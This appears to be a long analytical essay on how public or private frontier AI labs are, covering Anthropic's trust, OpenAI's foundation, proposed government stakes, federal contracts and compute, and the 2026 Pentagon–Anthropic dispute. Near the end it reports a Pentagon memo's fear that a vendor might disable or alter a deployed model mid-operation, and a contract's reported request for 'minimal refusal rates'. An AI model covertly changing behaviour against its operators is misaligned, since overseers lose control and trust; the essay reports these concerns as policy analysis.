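The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees elect a majority of the directors and can remove them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. At first the trustees could choose only one of five directors, a number due to rise to three as time passed or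 Anthropic raised money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have a reason to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit when a decision has consequences far beyond Anthropic.

The trustees' power comes from choosing directors, who supervise the managers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. The founders' share normally decides the remaining board seats, so the two groups between them elect every director.

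Before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it. The filing partly answers this, since buyers of Class A shares can't outvote the founders. But Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees, who vote through Class E shares, join them. On that reading, the trust is protected from outside investors but not from founders and employees voting together, and their wealth also depends on the company.

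### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is still unlisted, so outsiders know its structure mostly from its own announcements. By its account, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the operating company after the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft held slightly more, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have probably reduced these percentages. The foundation nevertheless appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

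Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company's value rises, whereas OpenAI's foundation gains billions of dollars to spend on charity. That probably affects how the foundation's directors view a profitable but risky product. Nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect, which makes it hard to see the foundation as an outside check.

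OpenAI's foundation gives government a role that Anthropic's trust does not. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI negotiated its restructuring with those of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general published conditions under which the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can halt a model's release. This modest form of political control comes from charity law and gives neither state any OpenAI stock.

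### Whether the charters serve the public

The two companies' public benefit charters give no government any shares, votes or board seats. Whether they add normative publicness depends first on which public values are meant. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is so broad that directors could defend nearly any release by arguing that a careful lab has to stay ahead of careless ones, so the charter alone adds little. The trust and the foundation add somewhat more, because a director who ignored the mission could lose their seat. They are probably associative institutions in Moulton's terms.

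There is not much evidence that these bodies change what the labs do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports this. In late October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. People with these backgrounds may well notice when a company is badly run, but they are less likely to know whether a model is safe to release. A case in which directors gave up a large profit for the mission, despite objections from the founders or investors, would be better evidence that these bodies matter.

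### Three government holdings

Income rights entitle a shareholder to part of a company's profits and of the proceeds if it is sold. Control rights let the holder make or block decisions. An ordinary share carries both in proportion, but three recent government holdings show how disproportionate the two can be.

In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a stake of 9.9%. The $8.9 billion came from grants and other program money that the government had already promised Intel. The government took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. It also got a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders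 but doesn't forbid it.

The government's holding in US Steel is a single "golden share", which carries special powers unrelated to its value. Japan's Nippon Steel accepted this in June 2025 to win approval to buy the company, after President Biden had blocked the purchase. The share pays no dividend. Its holder can appoint one director and veto a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, the transfer of jobs abroad, cuts to promised investment and some plant closures. The powers belong to Donald Trump while he is president, then pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary had told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the veto.

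China's government has taken "special management shares" of about 1% in subsidiaries of Chinese internet companies. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid roughly 10.7 million yuan, then about $1.5 million, for 1% of an operating subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. According to Weibo's annual reports, the investor can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing. A similar investor owns 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and chose one of its three directors.

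| Holding | Size | Income rights | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel | 9.9% | In proportion to its shares | Almost none; votes with the board |
| US government in US Steel | One share | None | One director; veto over listed decisions |
| State-backed investor in Weibo's subsidiary | 1% | Very small | One of three directors; veto over some content and financing |
| Founders' Class F share in Anthropic | One share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
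| Trust's Class T share in Anthropic | One share | None | Elects a majority of the board |

Intel would rank as the most public of the three companies with a government holding if public ownership were measured by percentage of stock, although its government shareholder has the least say. The three dimensions of publicness suggest recording a golden share mainly as political control. It resembles a regulator's veto, except that it binds only one company and a private agreement created it.

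In both American cases, the government bargained with something the company wanted. Intel wanted its grant money, and Nippon Steel needed permission to buy U.S. Steel. Officials would need similar leverage to get a golden share in an AI lab. A grant probably wouldn't provide it because the labs have private funding, so a permit or other approval is a more plausible source.

### The 2026 proposals

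President Trump said on June 5, 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in the labs.

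Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the biggest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. A seven-member commission would hold and vote the stock. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have to separate the two, so Google's AI business would lose the advertising revenue that now helps pay for its models.

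In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Owning half the stock would not secure equal representation at Anthropic or OpenAI. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would normally carry about 25% of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the whole board, whoever owns the stock. A law that delivered what Sanders describes would have to override both companies' arrangements, and the companies would surely challenge it in court.

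On July 2, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also floating the idea that every leading AI company should give 5% to US sovereign funds. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in Anthropic.

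None of these plans had produced a government shareholding in a frontier lab by early December 2026. In an interview with TIME published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs, and when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports no terms or timetable. OpenAI had announced no agreement on its 5%. Sanders's bill, which Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says would fund dividend payments and housing, had not become law. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

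### Sharing the gains and having a say

Sanders argues that the public should get part of what AI earns because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. Altman has made a related argument that a public financial stake is the best way to share the benefits. The case for sharing AI's earnings requires only income rights, and its strength depends on the size of the stake. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% of it a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. At the same payout rate, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give each person about $6 a year.

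The labs would have to supply that money as dividends, or the fund would have to sell shares. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors not to expect dividends. A fund that owned half of a company and sold 5% of its shares every year would own about 30% of the company after ten years, so it probably could not both pay out the money and keep its votes. Sanders's office also maintains that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. That is true in the sense that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the stock, but a crash would hurt people who had come to rely on the payments.

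Taxes are the obvious alternative for sharing gains, and they don't change who owns the companies. One advantage of a stake over a profits tax is that it gains value while a company is growing fast and reporting little profit. This describes the labs' recent history fairly well.

The case for a democratic say depends on control rights. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the commission could use its votes to block decisions it thought harmful. Congress can already do this by passing laws. But a law has to specify in advance what it forbids, while an owner can decide matters that no law foresaw, such as who should run the company. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership roughly this way in 1986, as control over whatever the contract leaves open. But the seven appointees might not use that control as voters wished. Voters could not remove them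 directly, and the list from Congress would limit a president's choice but not eliminate it.

### Owning what the government regulates

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. He counts these plans among them. The pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they were wrong each time. Thierer is also objecting to government control, and a stake like the one in Intel gives the government very little of that.

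David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). The danger is that officials could use a lab's models against their opponents, and the lab could use the state's power against its competitors. The first risk is realistic, since the Chinese state's 1% stake in Weibo comes with a veto over content. Sanders's independent commission is meant as a safeguard, but any stake strong enough to give voters a real say would also be strong enough for a bad government to misuse.

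Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government that owned half of the labs would have a reason never to let them fail. It probably would, but in 2008 officials rescued banks they did not own because they feared what a collapse would do to everyone else. A lab that enough businesses relied on might also be rescued, even if the government had no stake in it.

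The conflict between regulating a company and profiting from it is harder to answer. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises it about OpenAI's offer. If a safety order reduces a lab's profits, a government with shares in the lab loses money too. It already loses some through corporate tax. Let *t* be the tax rate and *s* the government's share of the company. For each dollar of taxable profit that an order destroys, the government gives up

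*t* + *s*(1 − *t*)

At the federal tax rate of 21%, the government receives 21 cents of each dollar of pre-tax profit without owning a stake. A 5% stake would raise its share to about 25 cents, and a 50% stake to about 60 cents. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would add little to the government's existing conflict of interest, while Sanders's plan would nearly triple it.

The calculation leaves out favoritism, which may matter more. Every profitable company pays tax, so the tax gives officials no reason to prefer one lab to another, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give them a reason to regulate OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic. Altman's idea of 5% from every leading lab would mostly remove that problem among those labs, but not for new competitors. The calculation also leaves out vanity. In the TIME interview, Trump said that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.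 A president who follows a share price that closely might hesitate to sign an order that would lower it.

### Influence without shares

Share registrations list formal rights, but much of the influence between governments and companies is informal. One of Anthropic's trustees ran the Federal Reserve, another once advised Senator John McCain, and a third belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. OpenAI's board has included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Such people may make a lab more sympathetic to officials or better at resisting them, and it's impossible to tell which from their former jobs alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dined with Trump the day before the TIME interview, and stockholders have no right to know what, if anything, they agreed on.

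Intel's case shows how strong informal pressure can be. On August 7, 2025, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan went to the White House four days later and kept his job, and on August 22 Intel announced that the government would become a shareholder. The deal's terms gave officials almost no control over Intel, but Trump had put Tan's job in doubt before the government owned any of the new shares.

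## What contracts and accounts show about public money and compute

Federal agencies have bought AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI since 2025, but they have committed far less money than the announcements suggest. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to all four labs, each with a ceiling of $200 million. It initially committed about $2 million to each, or 1% of the ceiling.

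### The main contracts

The Pentagon awards are "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that the military uses for research and prototypes outside the normal purchasing rules. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototype AI for both combat and office work. xAI's award appears under the name AIQ Phase LLC. OpenAI had received the same kind of award a month earlier.

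| Lab | Agreement | Ceiling | Committed on public record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon prototypes, June 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 | Runs to June 2027 |
| OpenAI | Cyber Command training, October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | Due to end in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pentagon prototypes, July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million by August 2025 | Canceled in February 2026 |
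| Google | Pentagon prototypes, July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million at signing | Original completion date July 2026; Gemini in military use |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Pentagon prototypes, July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million at signing | Original completion date July 2026; Grok in military use |

OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026 to let the military use OpenAI models across its classified networks. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were among eight companies that signed agreements in May to supply AI for those networks. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

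Civilian agencies got the labs' products for almost nothing at first. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA 2025). Later that month it arranged the same price for Claude. Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. OpenAI would charge agencies by use, at half its normal price and with no minimum order, under a new agreement that GSA expected to take effect in October 2026.

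### Why a ceiling is not revenue

A ceiling is the most an agency may spend under an agreement. The agency obligates money within that limit, legally committing itself to pay if the company does the work. The company earns revenue as it delivers, and has no claim to the rest of the ceiling if the agency never orders more work. When the Pentagon made the four awards, Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that they would total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option.

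HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's record of OpenAI's Pentagon award, shows that the Pentagon extended the agreement by a year but had obligated only $2.0 million by the end of March 2026. Under a separate contract that hardly anyone noticed, Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for what HigherGov lists as "AI platform training". Poulson observed in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this was about 75% more than the Pentagon award, supposedly worth $200 million, had produced.

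The totals may be higher. Poulson notes that other transaction agreements don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending. The record of Anthropic's award, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, ends in August 2025, and public databases are unlikely to show payments for classified work. The Pentagon may well have paid OpenAI much more since their classified agreement. But across federal AI purchases, contract ceilings exceed the money committed. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza counted contracts potentially worth $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8%.

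### Government's share of sales

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million contract ceiling in a single year, it would have supplied about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The Pentagon initially committed $2 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 16 minutes. The full ceiling would be about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was more than $40 billion in August.

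If *P* is a lab's private sales and *G* is what government pays it, government's share of the total is

*G* / (*P* + *G*)

The share reaches one half when *G* equals *P*, so government would have to pay Anthropic another $67 billion a year on top of its private sales. That is nearly half of all federal technology spending, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $140 billion a year and of which AI is a small part.

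Lockheed Martin is largely publicly funded. According to its 2024 annual report, the US government supplied 73% of its $71 billion in sales, and international customers, mostly governments, supplied another 26%. The Martin Company, a predecessor of Lockheed Martin, was just as dependent on public money in 1958. For Anthropic to reach 73% without losing any private customers, the US government would have to pay it about $182 billion a year, which is more than the government spends on all technology.

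Figures for direct contracts leave out sales through other companies. The software firm Palantir built Claude into systems it sold to the military. An agency's payment to Palantir is government revenue for Palantir, but whatever Palantir pays for the model looks like a private sale in the lab's accounts. This matters because Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and other established contractors, rather than the labs, hold most of the value of federal AI contracts in Dawson and colleagues' data.

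The $7.2 billion in obligations still allows a rough upper limit on government's share of Anthropic's sales. If all of it went to Anthropic in one year, and none of it was already counted in the company's revenue, that share would be just under 10%. The real share must be far lower, unless agencies buy a great deal of AI under contracts that Dawson and colleagues did not classify as AI.

xAI is harder to place because its parent, SpaceX, launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA. By Crow and Bozeman's method, the AI business counts separately, so the rockets don't make it publicly funded. They do give SpaceX more to lose from a quarrel with officials than its AI contracts would suggest.

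### Private compute

Compute is the only cost large enough that public help with it could change how a lab is funded. Kahn traces at least $475 billion of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in commitments to cloud services, including $389.9 billion for services from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Chip leases account for most of the rest.

*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) compiled some of the details from public reports before the company's filing appeared. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. At that price, the full $200 million from the Pentagon would cover about five days' rent. Anthropic also promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years.

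Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised cloud providers. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, which would cover roughly 2% of its cloud commitments. But Mowshowitz calculated that, before its public offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash.

### What the state supplies

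The federal government owns powerful computers, but not on the AI labs' scale. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 processors and draws about 30 megawatts, a tenth of Colossus 1's power. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much larger machine for Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, less than half the number Anthropic rents at one site. Scientists in many fields also compete for time on the national laboratories' machines, so no AI lab could expect exclusive use of one.

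President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research in fields such as fusion energy and new materials. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

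The Genesis Mission differs from the Manhattan Project in its funding. The government paid for the factories that made the bomb, but in the Genesis Mission it mostly wants to use what the companies have already built. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced a little over $320 million in early investments across all recipients. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. At that rate, it would spend $320 million in about six days.

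The mission could still give AI labs access to things they can't easily buy, including the national laboratories' decades of experimental data and equipment that can test a model's predictions. The executive order calls for rules on who may use the data and who owns the resulting inventions, so an AI lab that wanted access would have to accept some political control. So far, AI labs seem mostly to be supplying models to the national laboratories rather than getting data or equipment access from them. OpenAI, for example, describes deploying its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

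Federal land and permits may help the labs sooner. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centers. President Trump also ordered agencies that month to speed up permits for large data centers. An earlier order from President Biden, which Trump revoked, would have required developers on federal sites to bring new clean power and buy a share of their chips from American factories. Developers would have received much the same land under Biden's order, but with more political control.

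Public support for electricity is harder to trace to any lab. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for its data centers. Some of that power may run a lab's models, but the loan won't appear in the lab's accounts. Federal contract data don't help either, since Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found it impossible to tell how much of the contract money goes toward building data centers.

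#### Guarantees

Government could also lower the cost of private compute by guaranteeing loans. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for loans to buy chips, then withdrew the remark. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers.

A guarantee is valuable because lenders charge less when taxpayers will cover a default. If a lab borrows an amount *B* at an interest rate of *j* with a guarantee, instead of *i* without one, it saves

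*B*(*i* − *j*)

a year. On $100 billion of debt, a fall from 9% to 5% would save $4 billion, five times the combined ceilings of the four Pentagon awards. Government might pay nothing for years, so the support would not show up among federal contracts. But officials would have good reason to demand a say in the company's borrowing and spending, as any guarantor would.

### Whether a customer is a funder

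Wamsley and Zald counted a defense contractor as publicly funded because of its sales to government. On their view, every agency that pays for ChatGPT is a funder of OpenAI, though a very small one. The objection is that an agency buying the same product as a bank, on the same terms, has no more power over the company than the bank does. It seems reasonable to count the purchase as public funding but give it little importance unless the company would struggle to replace the customer or has to accept special conditions.

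The Pentagon's four agreements with AI companies have special conditions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four require the companies and the military to share information with each other. The documents concern prototypes that the labs would adapt to military needs, so the Pentagon had more say in the work than an ordinary subscriber, such as a bank, would have.

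One version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a military user's request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the language and that the final contract doesn't contain it. In either case, officials asked for a special version of the product although they had committed only a few million dollars to a company that earns tens of billions. The size of a contract is therefore a poor guide to how much influence officials seek through it.

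At civilian agencies, the labs have been subsidizing the government. GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, well above the combined ceilings of the Pentagon awards. The labs probably gave up less than that, because agencies would have bought less at full price and the total may include savings from other AI companies. Still, a lab that charges an agency $1 is giving up revenue for a chance to win the agency's business later, so it has not received public funding in any useful sense.

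#### Tax breaks and permits

Tax breaks can be worth more than contracts. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Exempting $10 billion of servers from a 6% tax saves $600 million, three times the ceiling of a Pentagon award. But the saving goes to the owner of the servers, often a company like Amazon, and the lab gains only if the owner lowers its prices.

It makes more sense to count only tax breaks aimed at a narrow group as public funding, because counting every tax break would make almost any company with a factory partly public. Kettl similarly counted taxpayers who receive special deductions as part of government by proxy. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to support extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion, which is likely more than any sale of software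 to the government would bring in.

A permit counts as political control because, like a bank's charter, it is an exercise of political authority. Government gives up no money by granting one, and counting it as funding too would record the same decision twice. Access to federal land can involve both permission and a subsidy. A company that leases a site at the market rent has received only permission, but if the rent is below market, the difference is a subsidy.

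#### How the answer changes the classification

These distinctions matter only if they can change a lab's classification from privately to publicly funded. The table applies the formula for government's share to Anthropic, using private sales of about $67 billion a year and counting subsidies as part of *G*. In the last two rows, its $800 billion in compute commitments is assumed to fall evenly over ten years. Every row except the first is hypothetical.

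| What government provides in a year | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The money first committed to Anthropic's Pentagon award | $2 million | 0.003% |
| The full Pentagon ceiling | $200 million | 0.3% |
| A guarantee that saves 4% interest on $100 billion | $4 billion | 6% |
| All federal AI obligations in Dawson and colleagues' count | $7.2 billion | 10% |
| A 35% tax credit on $100 billion of data centers | $35 billion | 34% |
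| Half of the compute commitments | $40 billion | 37% |
| All of the compute commitments | $80 billion | 54% |

On the evidence so far, Anthropic and OpenAI are both privately funded under any sensible definition. Counting government purchases as funding makes almost no difference because the purchases are so small. Including tax credits and compute could change the result a great deal, though even a very generous tax credit would leave most of the funding private. The public share exceeds one half only in the row where government pays the whole compute bill.

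A lab could lose much of its independence well before that point. Government might supply only a tenth of a lab's compute, but on machines the lab needs to finish training its next model and cannot rent elsewhere. Officials would then have more leverage over that lab than over one that makes a third of its sales to agencies but has private customers waiting for the same capacity. Rainey's test for IBM, whether it could manage without dealing with government, suits compute better than a percentage.

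### How far agencies depend on the labs

A few labs supply a large share of the government's AI, though only a tiny share of their revenue comes from government. The available figures mostly measure access. GSA's agreements give roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Brookings counted contracts instead, and found that only 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts in 2026, up from 17 in 2022. An employee with a login may never use it, and an agency without an AI contract may use a model through GSA or inside other software, so none of these numbers measures how much work would stop if a lab withdrew.

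The best evidence comes from a case in which the government replaced a lab. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute. Brookings cites reports that the military used Claude in combat, through its Palantir contract, during the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the terms of the earlier bargaining-power table, Anthropic's share of the military's classified AI work (*g*) was close to 1, while the government's share of Anthropic's revenue (*r*) was close to 0.

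That should have strengthened Anthropic's position, but the Pentagon could replace its models fairly quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, a little over six months after the break. Michael also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military targeting and intelligence system, liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, but he had ordered the switch and had reason to praise the replacements. His 90% figure is easier to believe, since reporters could check it against the deadline at the end of the month.

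Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the government's website, where users could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email. Agencies can have a contract with a leading lab and still get much less from its models than an ordinary customer does.

GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini when it opened in December 2025. By the end of August 2026 it also offered ChatGPT and Grok, and an official said the Pentagon wanted to avoid being locked in to one supplier (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Kettl would approve, since a buyer with several suppliers can replace one that fails or refuses. If three labs each did a third of the work and one left, the other two would each have to do 50% more, which is hard but possible.

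Spreading the work across several labs makes the government less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on the group. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were willing to supply what Anthropic would not. If all four had insisted on the same limits, officials would have had to accept those limits, use weaker models or find a legal way to force the labs to drop them. No government laboratory could have replaced the companies, so officials lacked the in-house alternative that Bell's panel had wanted to preserve.

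Some of the government's dependence on AI labs is hidden inside other companies' software. Figma, which makes design software, told investors in May that it had built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies, and that a lasting ban on Anthropic might hurt those sales (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)). An agency that bought Figma's software to design web pages may not have known it was also relying on an AI lab.

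Government can also affect a lab's revenue from other customers, an effect the usual measure of public funding misses. Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its sales and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A bank or a defense supplier, for example, might drop Claude to stay on good terms with officials. The company's early results showed little sign of this. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, just after it lost the Pentagon contract.

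## What orders, court rulings and clearance rules show about political control

The Pentagon had committed about $2 million to Anthropic when it demanded new terms for the military's use of Claude. The resulting dispute is the best test so far of how much control a government can get over a private lab without owning any of it. It is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over internal memos.

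### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 the military got its own version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

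Those prohibitions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if officials had broken the terms. It also could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar language in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

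Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave different reasons for his positions on lethal weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, the kind of warning any manufacturer might give about its product. His argument about surveillance was more political. He wrote that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so a lawful use could still be harmful.

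The Pentagon answered that elected officials and the law should settle such questions, not a supplier. The Bell Report had also called for officials to make the government's decisions, but it did not say that a company must sell the government whatever it asks for. Price had welcomed a contractor's freedom to decline.

### Two threats and two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that can bar a company from government work, either directly or as a supplier to contractors. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats implied conflicting views of Claude, as too dangerous to use and as too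 important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense.

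The Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote a four-page justification afterward, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Michael had also been leading the negotiations with Anthropic, and on March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

There are two court cases because the Pentagon relied on two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies excluded under the 2018 law take their challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

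| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | In the defense act for 2011 | 2018 |
| What it protects | National security computer systems | Agencies' information technology more broadly |
| Whose interference counts | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down on August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026; rehearing request pending in late November |

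### The government's case

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. He argued that nobody can fully inspect an AI model, so the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" from a company it no longer trusted. He also cited Anthropic's statements to the press.

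Two incidents had added to the distrust. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic probably saw this as a concession, but it would have sounded like a veto to an officer planning an operation. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned another contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

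In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what the system will do. That concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in its accounting department.

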